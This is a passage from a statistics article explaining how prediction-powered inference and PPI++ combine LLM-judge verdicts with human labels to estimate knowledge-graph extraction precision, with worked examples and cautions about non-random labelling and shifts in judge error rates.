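Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating the two error rates separately. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I*, give a clear account of it for search engines. Applied to triples, the estimate is

(judge's pass rate on all triples) + (average of human label minus judge label on the labelled triples),

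where a label is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong". On average, the first term equals *p*. If people label a random sample, the second term equals θ − *p* on average, so the sum is θ. This holds however biased the judge is.

Suppose that people label 200 random triples and the judge has already checked all the triples in a large collection, passing 92%. The 200 labels divide as follows:

| | People accept | People reject | Total |
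|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 170 | 16 | 186 |
| Judge rejects | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

The judge accepted 14 more triples than the people did, so the average difference is −14 ÷ 200, or −7 percentage points. The estimate is 92% − 7% = 85%.

The human labels alone would give 172 ÷ 200, or 86%. The corrected estimate is one percentage point lower because the judge passed 93% of the labelled triples but only 92% of the whole collection, which suggests that the sample happened to be slightly more accurate than the collection.

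The difference is −1 for 16 triples, +1 for two and 0 for the other 182. Its variance is 18 ÷ 200 − 0.07² = 0.0851, so the standard error (roughly half of a 95% margin) is √(0.0851 ÷ 200), or 2.1 points. For the human labels alone, the standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 200), or 2.5 points. People would have to label about 283 triples to get the same precision without the judge.

With the same 200 labels, the error-rate correction would give 84% with a standard error of 4.0 points, which is less precise than using the human labels alone. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 28 wrong triples. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the error-rate correction when the samples are large and random and the judge is imperfect but better than chance.

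The human labels also determine what the estimate measures. If people check whether the source text supports each triple, the estimate measures support, even if the judge was checking truth from memory. A judge that applies a different definition disagrees with people more often, which makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

### When a judge is worth including

The gain depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. These examples all have 200 labels, of which people accept 172:

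| Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.0 points | 1,210 |
| 16 | 2 | 2.1 points | 283 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.2 points | 120 |

With an excellent judge, 200 human labels are as informative as 1,210 would be alone. With the judge in the last row, they are less informative than they would be without a judge. A judge is less likely to help when the extractor is very accurate. If 97% of triples are correct, human labels vary so little that a judge helps only if it disagrees with people on fewer than about 3% of triples.

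A refinement called PPI++ keeps a bad judge from making the estimate much worse. The plain estimate in the example can be written as 86% + (92% − 93%), and PPI++ multiplies the adjustment in brackets by a weight λ. A weight of 0 ignores the judge and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight here is about 0.77, which gives an estimate of 85.2% with a standard error of 2.0 points. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as human labels alone. People normally have to estimate the weight from the same labels, so this guarantee is weaker for small samples.

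With the best weight and a judge that has checked a very large collection, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the human and model labels. The correlation is 0.57 in the example, which saves 32% of the labels, and 0.64 for the medical judge, which saves 41%. Using the medical judge's verdicts to form two strata saves the same amount, because both methods remove the part of the variation that the verdict explains. The choice between them is mostly practical, since stratification has to happen before people start labelling, while PPI++ can use any random sample they have already labelled. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for choosing the sample size in advance, which reduce to the usual ones if the judge is uninformative.

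Weak judges save very little. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal gain from PPI++ when estimating which of two answers people prefer, because the model's preferences correlated weakly with theirs. Chen and colleagues tested similar data, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The average widths of their 90% intervals were as follows:

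| Method | Width, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | 76 to 96 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 |

PPI++ is clearly the best of the three. But each experiment had only 41 to 49 human labels, and by the usual formula those labels alone would give a confidence interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing useful. Any report of a corrected estimate should include a comparison with human labels alone.

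Lee and colleagues make that comparison for the error-rate correction. A judge that is equally good at recognising correct and wrong items must be right at least 85% of the time to beat human labels alone, even in the most favourable case, where half the items are correct. Applying their condition to a collection with 86% precision raises the required accuracy to 91%. None of seven judges met the condition on human preferences between chatbots, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on another set of comparisons.

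### Applications close to extraction

The climate-science graph mentioned earlier has nearly ideal data for this method. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, three people and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the quoted evidence supported each of 1,000 triples. The researchers sampled the triples before any filtering, so the results describe the extractor's raw output. Gemini agreed with the annotators' majority verdict on 97.7% of the triples, with a kappa of 0.80.

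The paper takes this as support for using Gemini in place of human validators on a large scale, but the same 1,000 labels could also correct Gemini's pass rate on the remaining triples. The kappa and the agreement rate imply that about 94% of the triples were supported. At that rate, an estimate from the human labels alone would have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference would reduce it to about 0.5 by adding Gemini's verdicts, which would match the precision of roughly 2,500 human labels alone.

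*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to a simple kind of extraction. A parser picked out each model's final answer from a conversation, and its mistakes distorted the models' scores. People checked a sample of the parser's output and recorded the right answer where it was wrong. The researchers then corrected the scores separately for each combination of model, task and set-up. Correcting each relation in a graph separately would also be sensible, because a judge may accept too many facts for one relation and reject too many for another. Each relation would then need its own human labels.

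Sometimes researchers need the extracted facts for a statistical analysis, and precision matters only because errors distort the result. In *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics*, Sondhi (2026) considers researchers who buy patient data that a model extracted from clinical records and want to know how a patient's characteristics affect the risk of an event such as death. The seller has a hand-checked sample but usually shares only summary figures such as sensitivity and specificity.

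Sondhi shows that two extractors with identical precision, recall and F1 can distort the result differently. The seller should instead report how the true values change, on average, with the extracted ones. For a single characteristic, this is one number. If the true value rises by 0.8 on average for each unit increase in the extracted value, an estimated effect of 0.40 is corrected to 0.40 ÷ 0.8 = 0.50. For several characteristics, it is a matrix, which also captures errors in one characteristic that depend on another. The correction substantially reduced bias on synthetic data, but it is approximate, especially for yes-or-no characteristics, and it assumes that extraction errors do not depend on the patient's outcome.

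### Labels that do not match the collection

All these corrections assume that the judge behaves on the labelled triples as it does on the rest. Reviewers can break this assumption by labelling whatever is convenient. If they check only triples that the judge accepted, they miss its wrong rejections. In the example with 200 labels, the average difference would then be −16 ÷ 186, or −8.6 points, and the estimate would fall from 85% to 83%. Labelling only short passages or familiar relations, where the judge rarely errs, would push the estimate up towards 92%. Reviewers can deliberately check more triples of some kinds if they record each triple's chance of selection and weight the labels accordingly.

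A change in the collection affects the two corrections differently. Take the judge that accepts 97% of correct triples and 60% of wrong ones. People measured its error rates, and its average difference of −5.5 points, on an old collection, and now want to reuse them on a new one:

| New collection | True precision | Pass rate | Estimate from old error rates | Estimate from old average difference |
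|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 86% | 92% | 86% | 86% |
| More wrong triples | 70% | 86% | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong triples that are harder to spot | 86% | 95% | 94% | 89% |

In the second row, the judge's error rates are unchanged, so the error-rate correction still works. The old average difference is too small because the judge now has more wrong triples to accept. Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction for this reason, and in their simulations it was the only method they compared that stayed unbiased when the share of correct items changed. In the last row, the judge rejects only 20% of wrong triples instead of 40%. Both estimates are too high, and the error-rate correction is further off because it divides by the small gap.

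A judge's error rates are likely to change when the extractor changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, Mistral Large accepted correct answers from Qwen 2.5 7B 38 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but the gap was only 9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on one model's answers reversed the comparison between them, and the resulting interval made the wrong conclusion look certain. The same problem could arise with two extractors if one returned vaguer triples, which judges tend to accept too readily.

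Fiedler recommends measuring the gap separately for each model and reporting it with a confidence interval. That requires human labels for every model, so reusing old labels no longer avoids most of the labeling work. Labeling a fresh random sample and applying PPI++ to it is safer for a new extractor or a new kind of document.
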